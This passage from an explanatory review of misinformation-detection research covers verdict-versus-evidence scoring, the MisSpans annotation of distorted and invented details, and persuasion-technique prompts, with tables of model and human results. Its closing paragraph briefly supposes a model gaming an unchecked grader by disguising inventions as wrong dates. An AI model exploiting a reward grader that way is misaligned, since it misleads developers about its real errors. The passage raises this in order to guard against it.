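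The models could give only two verdicts, "supported" or "refuted", and Wang and colleagues report no results by error type. They did, however, apply a stricter test, which a response passed only if the verdict was right and the explanation gave enough evidence for the decisive fact. With search tools, GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict on about 75% of the images but passed the stricter test on only 50.5%, so for roughly a quarter of the images it was right without giving enough evidence. Given only the picture, it was right about as often but passed the stricter test on 3.7%, though a model without search tools can hardly cite sources.

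Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, graded the explanations, so the exact figures depend on its grading. But the gap is large enough to show that a correct "false" verdict is poor evidence that a model has found the actual error. Scoring the explanation may be a better check than using a list of error types, because it can cover errors that nobody anticipated.

### Distorted details and invented ones

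For text, *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the distinction between misreporting and inventing. Two annotators marked every false detail in 280 fake news stories, each paired with a real story on the same subject, and assigned each detail a type. "Inconsistency" means the fake story changes something about a person, thing or event that both stories mention. "No mention" means the detail has no counterpart in the real story. A third type, "Others", is mostly for spelling and grammar.

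In one example, the real story reports that nearly 40% of surveyed American institutions had seen applications from foreign students drop. The fake one reports that almost 70% had seen an increase of at least 1% over the past two years. "70" and "increase" are inconsistencies, while "at least 1" and "in the past 2 years" are additions. The fake sentence also misspells "received", so it contains all three types of error.

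The table compares the agreement between the two annotators with the best results from 15 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Agreement between people | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Marking exactly the same words (F1) | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Marking overlapping words (F1) | About 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Naming the type (accuracy) | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.65 |
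| Naming the type (F1) | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The models seem better at naming an error's type than at finding the error, but the naming task was easier. Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct words first, and the accuracy figure includes sentences already marked "True", for which the model only had to repeat the label. A model that had to find the errors itself would name fewer of them correctly. The researchers didn't report a test of both steps together because the models had done so badly at finding errors.

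The results for human annotators are more encouraging. After several rounds of practice on the same 30 stories, they reached a kappa of 0.87 on the type of error, much higher than the 0.61 for seven labels on vaccine tweets. People can evidently tell a changed detail from an added one if they have clear rules and a reference text. But there were only two annotators, and they had discussed their disagreements at length, so an untrained team would probably do worse.

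Some annotation choices remained arguable. A real story reported that fans had denounced a football club for signing a goalkeeper convicted of murder. The fake version added "multitudes of supporters" who were happy to see him "vindicated at last". One annotator marked this as a single addition, since the real story never mentions the goalkeeper's own fans. The other marked two inconsistencies, because the fake version contradicts both his unpopularity and his guilt. The researchers preferred the second reading but accepted that both were defensible.

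Models had trouble with the same boundary. When a headline about Toshiba's Westinghouse filing for bankruptcy became one about Westinghouse "creating thriving job market for US citizens", Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the change an inconsistency, while DeepSeek's reasoning model labeled it "No mention" on the grounds that the real story doesn't discuss jobs.

The two types also fit the flood answer less well than their names suggest. If an answer credits the evacuation to a rescue league that never existed, and the reference credits the fire brigade, the claim about the league counts as an inconsistency because both texts describe the same evacuation. If the answer adds that the league handed out blankets, that detail counts as "No mention", as would a true detail that the reporter left out. Exaggeration has no type of its own, so "four hundred deaths" is an inconsistency like any other wrong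 figure. The labels record only how a statement relates to one reference text, so someone still has to find out whether the league exists.

### A reminder that persuasion is not proof

A model might also judge better if it is instructed to keep two questions separate. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with persuasion in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used GPT-4o to identify the persuasive techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the techniques into 13 groups, including appeals to authority, fear and group identity. Information about these techniques might help a model spot more falsehoods, but it might also lead the model to rate true claims that use them as less credible.

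GPT-4o-mini, a small and now superseded model, rated how believable 280 short claims were on a scale from 1 to 7 while role-playing as 50 different American adults. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones came from news reports and official sources. All the claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The gap between the average ratings of true and false claims shows how well the model separated them.

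| Instructions to GPT-4o-mini | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A question about whether the claim is accurate | 0.77 |
| A reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't prove falsehood | 1.00 |
| A description of the techniques | 1.61 |
| The description and the reminder | 2.06 |

The reminder widened the gap, whether used alone or with the description. When given both, the model rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it did with no instructions.

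The description of techniques helped Gemini 2.5 Flash tell true claims from false ones only when it came with the reminder. Guo and colleagues tested the model on claims for which it reported having no reliable facts. The gap between its belief in true claims and in false ones was 0.88 points with no instructions, fell to 0.44 with the description alone, and rose to 1.96 with both. The description alone lowered its belief in true claims but not in false ones.

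The reminder's effect on GPT-4o-mini was less clear-cut than the table suggests. When given the description of techniques, the model rated the true claim above the false one in about 81% or 82% of pairs, with or without the reminder. So adding the reminder mostly spread the model's ratings further apart without improving their order. The reminder was also more than a single sentence. It told the model to judge plausibility separately from style and to doubt only claims that were both persuasive and implausible.

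The same material helped people less. In an experiment with 749 American adults, the gap was 0.23 points larger with the description and reminder than with no instructions, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants found unfamiliar and close to zero on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same in every group. More participants dropped out of the groups with the longer instructions (15% against 8%), and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

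This applies to miscaptioned photos only by analogy. Inferring that a claim is false because it sounds manipulative resembles inferring that a photo is fake because its caption is wrong. In each case one property gives some evidence about another but doesn't prove it, and the reminder helped models that had confused the two. But Guo and colleagues used written claims without pictures, and they changed a model's instructions, not the labels it learned from. Their false claims were all AI-written, so the results may not apply to falsehoods that people write. A closer test would be to tell a model that a false caption doesn't make a photograph fake, and then count how many genuine photographs it still rejected.

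### What separate scores cost

Automated labelling has made separate scores fairly cheap. VeriTaS cost about $16,500 for 25,000 claims, or 66 cents each, plus computing time for the one model that the researchers ran themselves. The price is low because professional fact-checkers had already done the expensive work, such as finding the original photo. Somebody still has to do that work for a new post.

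Human labels take more work to produce. In the final part of MisSpans, after several practice rounds, one of two annotators marked each story, and the other marked it again and reconciled the differences. A team that only wants to know whether a claim is acceptable may do better with one simple label, since agreement in VeriTaS was 97.5% on integrity, compared with 72.8% on authenticity.

However reliable it is, integrity is the wrong measurement for anyone who needs to know whether a picture is real. Clearer rules for staged scenes and screenshots are a better response to poor agreement on authenticity.

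Even when a dataset separates the kinds of error, later studies may merge them. VERITE, the collection of pictures and captions used to test DEFAME, has two categories of misleading pair. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of when a detector has enough evidence to give a verdict, counts both as "false", which leaves 338 truthful examples and 662 misleading ones. This is enough to test whether a detector recognises misleading pairs, but not whether it handles one category better than the other.

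A label for the kind of error is of little use unless someone checks that it is right. The reward that Yuan and colleagues used for SEVA had no such check. A developer who wants to penalise inventions more heavily than wrong dates would first have to measure how often the grader confuses the two. Otherwise, a model could lower its penalty by writing inventions that the grader mistakes for wrong dates.
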